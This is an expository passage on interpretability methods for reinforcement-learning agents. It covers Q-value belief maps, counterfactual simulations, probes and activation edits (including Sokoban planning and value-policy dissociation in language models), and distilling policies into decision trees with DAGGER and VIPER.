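An accurate Q-value is a single number, and different futures can add up to it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that one cannot in general recover the expected future from Q-values. In their example, an agent goes up or down at a fork, then reaches a second fork and chooses again. After going up, it gets a reward of 2 for going up again and 1 for going down. After going down, it gets 1 for going up and 2 for going down again. There are no other rewards and no discounting. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, and the starting state has a value of 2 whether the agent plans to go up twice or down twice.

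The paper concludes that explanations of this kind are impossible after training, but its example doesn't support a claim that strong. Someone with the full table of Q-values and a map of the forks could find both routes by following the highest value at each fork. The argument does hold for methods that use only the Q-values at the start, including those that would predict an agent's future by finding earlier agents with similar Q-values. Even a map can't show what the agent experienced in training, which produced the Q-value estimates and may differ from what the map shows now.

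Yau and colleagues therefore record the missing information while the agent learns. Next to each Q-value they keep a belief map H(s, a), which holds the expected number of future visits to every state and action, discounted like the rewards. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a one in the entry for (s, a) and zeros elsewhere, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The rule is the Q-learning update with 1(s, a) in place of the reward. At the first fork, "up" and "down" have equal Q-values, but the finished map for "up" has ones for that move and for going up again, while the map for "down" has its ones on the lower route.

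Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing the results gives the Q-value. For "up" at the first fork, that is 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The researchers prove that this always holds if the values and maps are stored in tables that start at zero, and if each state and action has a fixed reward. The sum and the Q-value both start at zero and change by the same rule at the same time, so they stay equal after every update.

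Their blackjack experiment compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed store of past hands. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map for drawing another card at 7 against a dealer's 5 showed that it overestimated the chance of going bust later in the hand. A simulation with a fair deck would have reproduced the cautious play but would not have revealed this overestimate, because it would have dealt cards at the true odds. In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good, as in the fork example.

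The proof no longer applies to deep networks, because their weights start at random values instead of zero. A second network has to learn the maps, with errors of its own, and Yau and colleagues warn that it could attribute the wrong intention to an agent. The maps also grow quickly. The taxi game has only 500 states, and the researchers say the method suits small problems that are easy to draw. Above all, recording has to start before training begins, so the method cannot be used on an agent that has already been trained.

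### Forcing the other action in a simulator

With a simulator, one can make the agent take another action b, then let its policy choose all later actions and observe the outcome. This works for any agent, with or without a critic.

Van der Waa and colleagues wanted to handle questions about whole plans, such as why an agent went up and then right instead of going right until it hit a wall. They turn the question into a second set of Q-values, which favour the actions the user named, and add these to the agent's own:

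Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

The simulator then runs the agent on the combined values. The user's influence fades with the distance d from the starting state, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²). It falls to 37% at a distance of σ and to about 0.01% at 3σ, beyond which the agent practically follows its own policy. Classifiers translate both simulated paths into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur in only one path.

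They preferred this to forcing the user's exact actions because the agent can still depart from the plan where that leads to more reward later, and the simulation uses the agent's normal way of choosing actions. However, the simulated agent may not do what the user asked about. The method also works by adding to Q-values, so it needs an agent that has them, and errors in their size affect how firmly the agent sticks to the user's plan. In a survey, 82 people compared example explanations for a small grid world and tended to prefer ones that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers note that the best single move in such a simple grid was mostly obvious. The survey measured what people liked, but a later study tested what helps them. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* found that complete descriptions of a policy generally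 worked better than contrastive ones of the same size or larger.

Amitai and colleagues' COViz method forces just one action in each alternative path. At every step of a run, the program makes the agent take its second-best action, then lets the policy continue until the alternative path is seven steps long. It saves the result, reloads the original state and continues the normal run. In the resulting video, a red outline starts on top of the agent's car and moves away from it as the two paths diverge.

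To pick the states worth showing, the researchers first tried large gaps between Q-values, as in HIGHLIGHTS. The videos were nearly useless. In the states this selected, the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path straight after the forced action, so both cars ended up doing almost the same thing. A large estimated cost of switching thus did not mean a visibly different future. They chose states by the difference in value between the two end points instead:

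importance = |V(end of the actual path) − V(end of the alternative path)|

The agent's learned values therefore still influence which scenes people see, though not what happens in them.

In two studies, participants watched three drivers with different reward functions and judged which of two things, such as speed or changing lanes, each driver prioritized. The first study assigned each of 115 people to one type of explanation, and the second gave 49 people all three types in turn.

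| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both together | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone, and the two parts did not differ significantly. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice may have improved its results there, but the first study didn't have this problem and gave nearly the same result. Amitai and colleagues describe COViz and reward decomposition as better than random guessing even when used alone. That seems inconsistent with their sample question, which offers two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The comparison between groups doesn't depend on whether either method alone beat guessing.

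The bars and the video plausibly complement each other. The bars show what the agent estimates to be valuable but not how that looks on the road, and the video shows two futures but not which differences between them affect the reward the agent was trained on. However, participants did not enjoy the combination, which 53% ranked last, while 57% ranked COViz first.

Amitai and colleagues consider forcing only one action a weakness, since an agent can often correct one odd move immediately, and suggest forcing a sequence instead. *TalkToAgent*, by Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), forces sequences. A user types a question, and a language model chooses a type of simulation to answer it. An action counterfactual holds an action for a while ("What if we set the voltage of pump 1 to 2.5?"). A behaviour counterfactual makes the agent's actions more cautious or more aggressive. For a policy counterfactual,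 the language model writes a new controller in code, such as one that only switches a pump on and off, and runs it in place of the agent. Afterwards the original policy takes over again.

The behaviour type translates words into a number α and applies it to the actions the agent originally took:

new actionₜ = new actionₜ₋₁ + α(original actionₜ − new actionₜ₋₁)

If the agent set a pump to 2, 4 and 4 volts, a cautious version of that sequence with α = 0.3 is 2, 2.6 and 3.02, and an aggressive one with α = 1.5 is 2, 5 and 3.5. This is easy to compute, but it only adjusts past actions, whereas a truly cautious policy would also react to the different water levels that its caution produced.

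Kim and colleagues tested the system on a simulated plant with four connected water tanks, two pumps and a soft actor-critic agent that keeps the lower tanks at set levels. After the target for one tank changed, its level first moved the wrong way, and a user could ask what would happen if the agent did the opposite. The simulation showed that this tank's level would improve at once, but the other's would get worse, and overall control would suffer. The language model can also rewrite the reward function so that the simulation reports each type of reward separately. This gives a form of reward decomposition for an agent not designed for it, if a simulator is available.

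On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 picked the right kind of explanation 97.5% of the time with a few examples in its instructions and 96.6% without. These figures measure whether the system understood the question. The system made more errors when writing new controllers, and without a second language model to diagnose them, it often repeated the same one. The researchers judged the written explanations by examining examples, and did not test whether the explanations helped plant operators understand the agent better.

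### What the agent expects and what would happen

Q-values and belief maps summarise what happened in training, and "the agent expects" refers only to that summary here. A simulation shows what would happen under the simulator's rules. Yau and colleagues list reasons why the two may differ, including randomness, biased learning methods, a selective store of past experience and an environment that has changed since training. For example, if the ghost-and-pill agent trained with slow ghosts and now faces fast ones, its Q-values may assign almost no penalty to advancing at (3, 4), while a simulation with fast ghosts shows it being caught. The Q-values then help explain why a value-based agent would advance even though the simulation shows that it shouldn't.

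The simulation is the better guide for predicting consequences, as long as the simulator is accurate. Small errors can have large effects because the policy reacts to the simulated state. Suppose we force the original ghost-and-pill agent to advance at (3, 4), which in the real game would leave both the ghost and the pill at distance 3. Then z = 3 − 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the agent would retreat. If the simulator puts the ghost one step too far away, at distance 4, z is 0.5 and the simulated agent advances again.

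A simulator's errors also accumulate. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets seven steps in a row right about 70% of the time, and twenty steps about 36%. Kim and colleagues could ignore this problem because they tested their agent on the same simulated tanks it had trained on. A real plant's pumps and pipes would differ somewhat from the model, and an operator would need to know by how much before relying on its predictions.

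A learned simulator is likely to be least accurate for the actions people ask about. An agent that nearly always retreats at (3, 4) provides plenty of data on retreating there but hardly any on advancing. The same shortage makes a critic's estimate of Q(s, b) less reliable. Data from early training can help, because the agent was still trying many actions then.

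## Reading values and plans from the network's hidden layers

An agent that doesn't output Q-values may still compute something similar while choosing an action. For example, an actor network's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, could include an estimate of danger. To look for one, researchers keep the network's weights fixed and train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts a chosen quantity from the activations.

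### Building and testing a probe

The experimenter lets the agent play many episodes and saves the activations h(s) of one layer in every state. Each state also needs a label, such as the distance to the ghost or the return that the agent went on to collect. The probe predicts the label by

ŷ(s) = w · h(s) + b

and training finds the weights w and the constant b that make its errors smallest. The test should use states from other episodes, because neighbouring frames of one episode are almost identical. Researchers keep probes simple on purpose. A large network could work out the ghost's distance from the raw picture, so its success on a hidden layer would show little about that layer.

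Even a linear probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Retraining the probe with the labels shuffled among the states gives a baseline score for labels unrelated to the states. Training a probe on an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the success comes from the input, since even random layers preserve much of the input's information. A simple rule, such as "the nearer the pill, the higher the value", shows how well the label can be predicted without the network.

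Suppose the ghost-and-pill network has a hidden layer of two numbers, h₁ = g − p/2 and h₂ = p, and then computes z = h₁ − 2. This is the same policy as before. A probe for the pill's distance will learn w = (0, 1), because h₂ is that distance, and it will be right in all 121 states. But the network doesn't use h₂ to compute z, so the pill affects the action only through h₁.

An intervention can reveal this. The experimenter changes the activations in the middle of a run and lets the later layers finish the computation. Here are two attempts to make the agent at (3, 4) act as if the pill were at distance 1:

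| | h₁ | h₂ | Probe's reading | Probability of advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Change along the probe's direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Change by the natural difference | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |

The natural difference is the gap between the layer's activations in two real states, (3, 1) and (3, 4). It includes everything in the layer that changes when the pill moves, including the change in h₁ that drives the action. The probe's direction includes only what helps to predict the distance. A perfect probe therefore shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. A failed edit along the probe's direction doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information, because the network may use it in another form, as it does here.

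### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained for 250 million steps on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

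The researchers probed for two concepts. The first is whether the agent will step onto a given square again during the episode and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether it will push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. They labeled each square according to what the agent later did. The smallest probes took only the 32 numbers for that square as input.

Most squares are never visited again and have no further pushes, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with a given label and raises few false alarms. Probes given a 3 × 3 patch of activations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 for each of the four directions in which a box might move, while similar probes given the same patch of the board itself scored 0.40 to 0.42. For the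 agent's own steps, the scores were 0.85 to 0.87 with activations and 0.33 to 0.35 with the board. The low scores with the board show that the probes were not computing the routes themselves.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, often very early in an episode. The routes also change before the agent moves. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a short corridor, where it would block the agent's way to another box. A few updates later, they lead the box around by a longer route. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, which gave it 15 extra updates, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later behaviour.

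The time the agent takes to form a plan also suggests search. The researchers built levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor with another box at the far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent had to stand still for three steps first to solve that many. This pattern fits a plan that grows backwards from the far end, a little with each update.

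Altering the state shows whether the plan adapts. In five examples, the researchers added a wall across the planned route after the first step, and each time the arrows then showed a route around it. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the plan changed in only three. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the plan adapts. But they do show how the plan responds, whereas an ordinary altered-state query would reveal only the next action.

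To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. A linear probe has a vector of 32 weights for each possible answer, and they added this vector to the numbers for a square:

g′ = g + w

where w is, for example, the vector for "never". They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. The researchers wrote "never" onto the short route and the appropriate direction onto the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

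| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked in roughly 30% of levels in five of the six cases, so almost any disturbance on the short route sometimes sends the agent the other way. The probe vectors still did much better, especially for the agent's own route. Suitable edits with these vectors also enabled the agent to solve some of a further 200 levels, all of which it failed without extra time.

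A probe's predictive performance is nevertheless a poor guide to where an edit will work. The one-square probes predicted box pushes better from layer 2 (F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93) than from layer 3 (0.81 to 0.88), but edits to the box's route succeeded more often in layer 3. In the levels that the agent normally failed, box edits in layer 2 did no better than random ones.

### Values that other programs can use

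Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, looked for values in networks that had never trained on rewards. These networks control robot arms using camera images and a written instruction, and they learned by imitating recorded actions. The researchers froze them and collected 1,400 attempts at simulated household tasks. They gave every frame of a failed attempt the label 0. For a frame in a successful attempt, the label was 0.99 to the power of the number of steps left, so a frame 50 steps before the end got 0.61.

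For the Pi0.5 network, the best linear probe explained 74% of the variation in the labels on new attempts at familiar tasks, and 55% on unfamiliar tasks. A probe might achieve this partly by recognising easy tasks or estimating the elapsed time. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step. A Pi0.5 probe ranked 94.22% of 4,605 pairs correctly, and the average over ten versions was 92.16%.

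They also report 50.05% with shuffled labels, but any probe would score about 50% on this control because they shuffled by choosing at random which frame of each pair to count as the better one. Training a new probe on shuffled labels would have been more informative.

Two other comparisons suggest that much of the signal comes from the appearance of the scene. DINOv2 and CLIP, general image models not trained to control robots, did almost as well as Pi0.5, at 69% and 67% on familiar tasks. Random projections, which involve no learning, reached 56%. The features of any good image model probably show when a plate is close to its destination, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that Pi0.5 itself estimates its chance of success. The probes can also depend heavily on the tasks they were trained on. On a second set of robot tasks, one probe accounted for 87% of the variation on familiar tasks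 but did worse on unfamiliar ones than always predicting the average.

Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to choose actions. At each decision, Pi0.5 proposed 16 short sequences of actions, a simulator ran them all, and the probe scored the resulting scenes. On a plate-pushing task, success rose to 44.3%, compared with 33.7% for a random choice among the 16 and 26.7% for the policy's usual choice. On a wine-rack task, the corresponding figures were 44.0%, 36.0% and 35.7%. On a drawer task, the method made almost no difference.

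However, the program used the simulator as well as the probe to choose a sequence. If any sequences completed the task in the simulator, the program chose among those. Otherwise, it added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. Some of the improvement over random choice may therefore come from the simulator, and measuring how much would require a selector with the same access but no probe. The experiment also doesn't show whether Pi0.5 uses the value signal, because an outside program chose the sequences. That program took about 20 times as long per episode as the policy alone.

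A probe can also replace the critic during training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, a method for language models that learn from problems with checkable answers. A conventional critic is a second network about as large as the model. POISE instead uses a linear probe to estimate the expected reward on each problem from the model's activations and its uncertainty about each word it wrote. The model answers every problem twice, and the estimate from one answer serves as the baseline for the other, because a baseline that depended on the answer being scored would bias the updates.

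The probe predicted success rates more accurately than a separate critic in a test with one 4-billion-parameter model and a set of maths problems. However, it also had more information than the critic, since its inputs included activations from a written answer. The probe estimates how well the model will do on a problem, not the value of each possible action, so it can't be used to explain why the model chose one action over another.

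### Correct values, wrong actions

The experiments so far either found plans that the agent used or did not test whether it used the values. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested both whether information was present in the model and whether the model used it, and the two tests gave different answers. Their agents were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, which are general instruction-following language models that had not been trained by reinforcement learning on the study's tasks. A prompt described the situation, and the model replied with an action.

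One task was to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid within 24 steps. The agent could see only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed everything it had discovered so far. The smallest model reached the goal on 12.64% of the maps and went back and forth between the same moves on 81.2%. The other two models reached it on 54.57% and 58.14%. The second task was WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent searches, clicks on products and earns up to 1 point for buying something that matches a request.

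On the grid, the researchers defined the value of a move by the number of steps left after it:

V(s, a) = −(length of the shortest path from the next cell to the goal)

The experimenters counted only obstacles that the agent had already seen and treated unknown cells as free. If going up leaves 3 steps and going right leaves 5, the values are −3 and −5. These values assume perfect play from then on, whatever the agent's own policy would do, so they are not Q-values. They also depend on the optimistic treatment of unknown cells, so a cautious agent that preferred cells it knew to be free would sometimes count as wrong.

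WebShop has no map from which to calculate distances, so the researchers estimated values by sampling. For each of two or three products on a page, they had the model click on the product and finish the task 40 times, then averaged the rewards. This average estimates the click's Q-value under the model's own policy, with some sampling error. The probe compared the activations at the places where the prompt named two of the products and predicted which product had the higher average reward. In both tasks, the researchers recorded the activations before the model wrote anything.

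Luo and colleagues then checked the probe and the policy on the same states:

| Agent | Both right | Only policy right | Only probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
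| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

The policy was wrong while the probe was right in 34.2% to 58.3% of grid states and 39.8% to 43.9% of WebShop states. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation. The probe was right in almost all grid states, so the grid percentages nearly equal the policy's error rates. On WebShop, the models chose the better product in only 49% to 55% of states, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two products. The probe was about as accurate there in states where the policy was wrong (79% to 89%) as in the others (77% to 83%).

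It is less certain that the models had calculated the values themselves. The researchers compared the value probes with two simple rules, which were distance to the goal ignoring obstacles on the grid and word overlap between the request and the product in WebShop. A related probe for distances across the whole grid did much better than the grid rule on cells where an obstacle forced a detour. But the activations also contained the map, and another probe recovered all 25 cells correctly in 72% to 80% of states. A linear probe might combine this map information into a rough distance that the model never computed. A probe trained directly on the map, like the raw-board comparison in Sokoban, could show how much of the probes' success this explains.

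### Trying to make the values count

Luo and colleagues next tried to push the models towards the actions that the probe preferred. They measured how the gap

log π(a⁺) − log π(a⁻)

changed as they made the edit stronger, where a⁺ is the action the probe preferred and a⁻ is the alternative. The smallest edit along the probe's direction that should have changed the reading by the required amount had little effect in any layer. Larger edits in that direction worked in some layers, but without a consistent pattern across tasks.

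They had more success with a method they call Natural Value Transport, which applies the idea of the natural difference. They collected pairs in which the value differed by Δv and the activations by Δh, and fitted a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ B Δv

On the grid, the two prompts in each pair differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. In WebShop, each pair was two products on the same page. To raise an action's value, the researchers multiplied B by the desired change and added the result to the activations. This shifted the models' preferences more reliably, mostly in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits from a scrambled version of B consistently reproduced the pattern.

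Results improved for all three models when the probe chose the direction at each step. On 100 grid test maps, success rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen 7B, while GPT-OSS-20B (58% to 64%) and Qwen 32B (59% to 68%) each solved fewer than ten extra maps. Average WebShop rewards rose from 0.473 to 0.501, from 0.417 to 0.458 and from 0.358 to 0.452, in the same order. On the grid, the program also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the legal move the probe ranked highest, which may explain part of the improvement if the unedited runs had no such help.

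Even the successful edits don't show that the models choose moves by their value. When a cell changes from free to blocked, the activations reflect the obstacle as well as any change in the value of moves. An edit built from such pairs may therefore work by making the network respond as if a wall were in the way. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may alter more than value.

### Why the two studies may disagree

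The contrast between the Sokoban plans and the language models' values comes partly from the probes' labels. Bush and colleagues labelled each square with what the agent later did, so a good probe had to predict the agent's behaviour. If the agent had stored the best route but not followed it, a probe that predicted that route would have been marked wrong. Luo and colleagues labelled moves on the grid using a shortest-path calculation, regardless of what the model would do. Only labels that are independent of behaviour in this way can reveal a correct value that the policy doesn't use. The difference in labels doesn't explain why edits worked so much better in Sokoban, because a probe's labels don't guarantee that its vectors will affect the network.

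Training could explain that. The Sokoban agent earned its rewards by playing Sokoban, so training strengthened whatever helped it choose good moves. In saved copies from early training, its plans became easier to decode as it began to benefit from extra thinking time. The language models learned mostly from text. They may carry information about distances or suitable products because it helps them predict words, and their training may have done little to connect that information to choosing an action.

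The networks also differ in ways that affect the edits. The Sokoban agent has a separate set of numbers for each square and processes every square with the same weights, so one vector can represent "never" anywhere on the board. The researchers could edit all the squares along a route and repeat the edit at every step. In the language models, the grid edit changed the activations at only one position in the prompt, and the information that decides the move may come from elsewhere. Network design is probably not the full explanation, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a standard design for image recognition.

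Neither study separates these explanations. To test the role of training, one could train one of the language models on the grid by reinforcement learning and then repeat the probes and edits. If this training connects values to actions, edits along the probe's direction should start to work. To test the role of the labels, one could probe the Sokoban agent for a solver's best route in levels where the agent takes a different one. If the probe found that route, it would show that this agent, too, can contain a better answer than the one it acts on.

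## Copying the policy into a decision tree or another readable model

Distillation uses only the network's inputs and outputs, whereas probes and edits examine its activations. Researchers run the network on many states, record its action in each, and train a simpler model to reproduce those actions. If this surrogate policy is simple enough, people can tell from reading it what it would do in states nobody has tried.

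The readable model is usually a decision tree. It compares one input at a time with a threshold, and each result leads to either another comparison or a leaf, which holds an action. The earlier rule "advance when the ghost is at least 5 steps away" is a tree with one comparison, and it matches the ghost-and-pill agent's action in 106 of the 121 states. A tree needs at least 11 comparisons to match the agent in every state, because the border between advancing and retreating runs diagonally and each comparison can use only one of the two distances.

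### Copying one network into another

Distillation of agents was at first a way to save computing power. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, let trained DQN agents play Atari games, stored the images and Q-values, and trained a second network on them. They compared three things the second network could learn to reproduce: only the best action, all the Q-values, or a set of probabilities calculated from the Q-values by

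softmax(Q/τ)

where τ is a "temperature" that makes the probabilities more extreme as it gets smaller. On Breakout, copies trained on the raw Q-values reached 34% of the original's score, copies trained on the best action 78%, and copies trained on the probabilities 95%.

The raw Q-values did badly because actions often have almost equal values. Suppose two actions are worth 2.00 and 1.95. A copy that is off by 0.03 on each has a tiny squared error but may choose the other action. With τ = 1, the softmax probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, which are still almost equal. With τ = 0.01, the value that Rusu and colleagues settled on, they are 0.993 and 0.007.

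Distilled copies with a fifteenth of the original's parameters played about as well as the originals, and smaller ones, with 62,000 parameters, averaged 84% of the original score over ten games. But a network with 62,000 parameters is no easier to read than one with a million. Engineers still use distillation to fit a policy onto limited hardware, as in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025). Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues warn in *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) that the method has many versions, and that small differences between them can change what the copy optimises.

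### When the copy strays

In those experiments, the copies learned only from games that the original network played. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can go wrong. Suppose a copy makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the states that the original visits. One mistake may take it to a state that the original never visits, where it has no examples to go by, and it may then keep making mistakes until the game ends. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore grow like T²ε instead of Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the copy could make up to 10 mistakes per game on average instead of 0.1.

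For example, the ghost-and-pill network may retreat so early that the ghost never gets within two steps. A tree trained on the network's games then has no training examples with the ghost at distance 1. If the tree advances once too often and reaches such a state, its action depends on which leaf the state happens to fall into.

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAGGER, short for "dataset aggregation". The first copy trains on the original's games, as before. Then the copy plays, and the researcher runs the original network on every state the copy reaches to record what the original would have done there. These states join the earlier ones, a new copy trains on all of them, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the researcher keeps the copy that did best in validation. Labelling so many states would be tedious for a human expert, but with a network each label takes only one direct query.

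They prove that the best copy's extra cost is at most about

uTε

where ε is now the error rate on states that the copies themselves visit, and u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the original takes over straight afterwards. If the original can recover quickly from any mistake, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong step can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

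### VIPER, line by line

DAGGER treats every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which uses the original's Q-values to concentrate on the states where a mistake could be expensive. They wanted trees small enough for a computer to prove things about them. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset, and let the original network be the first player.
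2. Play M games with the current player, and label every state with the action that the original network would choose.
3. Add these labelled states to the dataset.
4. Draw a training set from the dataset, picking each state with a probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
5. Fit a tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one question at a time, choosing whichever best separates the actions. This tree is the next player.
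6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are N trees, and return the one that does best in validation.

The weight w(s) is the difference in value between following the network and taking the worst available action. In the value-based version of the ghost-and-pill agent, retreating at (3, 4) was worth 2 and advancing was worth −1, so the weight is 3. A state where the two actions differ by only 0.1 would appear in the training set a thirtieth as often. Huang and colleagues defined critical states in a similar way, but subtracted the average Q-value instead of the lowest.

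Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after enough rounds, the copy earns at most about Tε less reward than the original policy, where ε now measures weighted mistakes. The bound no longer includes the factor u because the weights already account for how much reward each mistake loses. However, the proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so it applies to a more general version of the method, not to VIPER itself. Any errors in the Q-values also carry over into the weights.

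VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAGGER when both copied a Pong agent. The agent was a DQN that played from images and always won 21–0. The trees instead received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. After 80 rounds of ten games, VIPER had a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) that also won 21–0, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. For an average score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459.

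Seven numbers are easier to read than an image, but a tree built on them can't show whether the network reacts to something else on the screen, as the Amidar agents did to the displayed score.

In the cart-pole task, the agent had to push a cart to the right while keeping a pole balanced on it. A tree with a single question earned the maximum reward, as the network did. A program proved in 1.5 seconds that the tree would not let the pole fall, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics. For half-cheetah, a simulated robot, the tree earned 4,014 points to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to follow by eye.

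A tree also makes it easy to calculate the smallest change of state that would switch its action. A program checks every leaf with a different action and finds the nearest state that leads there. This took about three seconds per state for the Pong tree. For a neural network with the same seven inputs, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had no answer for a fifth after an hour. But the result describes the tree, so someone still has to run the original network on the changed state to see whether its action switches too.

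Another of their experiments shows why this check matters. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in ordinary tests, but the verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wobbled back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail there, so using the tree to predict the network's behavior would have given the wrong answer. The researchers repaired the tree by adding a question at the top and proved that the new tree never loses, but the proof covers only the repaired tree.

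### Fewer disagreements, no reward

Bastani and colleagues also built an example environment in which counting disagreements gives the wrong answer. In one version, an agent has 30 steps and starts at position 0 in a corridor that runs from −9 to 9. At −8 it can go down to a reward of 30. Position 9 holds a reward of 29.5, and −9 is a dead end with no reward. The original policy walks left to −8 and goes down. The copy must be so simple that it can only go left everywhere or right everywhere.

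| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until the run ends | 10 | 10 |
| Steps where the original would act differently | 1 | 9 |
| Return (the original gets 30) | 0 | 29.5 |

"Always left" makes one mistake, when it walks past the way down at −8, and this costs everything. "Always right" disagrees at every position from 0 to 8. But at positions 0 to 7 a step to the right costs nothing, because there would still be time to turn round and fetch the larger prize. Only the step from 8 to 9 costs anything, and it costs 0.5. If one adds up

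V(s) − Q(s, copy's action)

along each path, the totals are 30 and 0.5, exactly the return that each copy loses.

VIPER's actual weight is slightly different, because step 4 assumes that a mistaken copy takes the worst possible action. In this environment, any unavailable action ends the run with nothing, so the weight is 30 at every position from −8 to 8. The weighted disagreements then add up to 30 for "always left" and 270 for "always right", so the wrong copy still looks better.

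Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, avoid this by scoring each action separately. Their trees use the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual play. Take the earlier example of the car with Q-values of 10 for braking, 9.9 for swerving and 0 for carrying on. VIPER would treat a tree that swerved as having made a 10-point mistake, whereas Li and colleagues' method counts a loss of 0.1.

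Their method also learns only from games the original policy played. They object that DAGGER adds states the original policy might never encounter, and that these states still affect the shape of the tree. On Pong, with small trees, their method scored about as well as VIPER, and its tree visited states much more like those the original policy visited. VIPER scored 21 with the extra states and −7.6 without them.

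All these weights are designed to preserve the return, not to help answer questions about the network accurately. In the corridor, "always right" is an excellent substitute for the original policy, but it misdescribes what that policy does at nearly every step. Someone who used it to predict the original policy's action at position 3 would answer "right", when the original goes left.

### When there are no Q-values

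Policies trained with PPO and similar methods give action probabilities but no Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues replace Q(s, a) with log π(a | s). With two actions, the weight becomes the log-probability of the chosen action minus that of the other. For the ghost-and-pill agent, this weight is |z|. At (3, 4), where z = −1, it is log 0.73 − log 0.27 ≈ 1.

The replacement is exact if the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, because log-probabilities and Q-values then differ only by a constant in each state, which cancels out. Some training methods push policies towards this form. For other policies, the weight measures how strongly the policy favours one action over another, not how much return depends on the choice. At (4, 4), z is 0 and so is the weight, so VIPER would never train on that state, even if advancing there usually got the agent caught. The largest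 weight, 8, is at (10, 0), where the ghost is as far away as possible and a wrong move probably matters very little.

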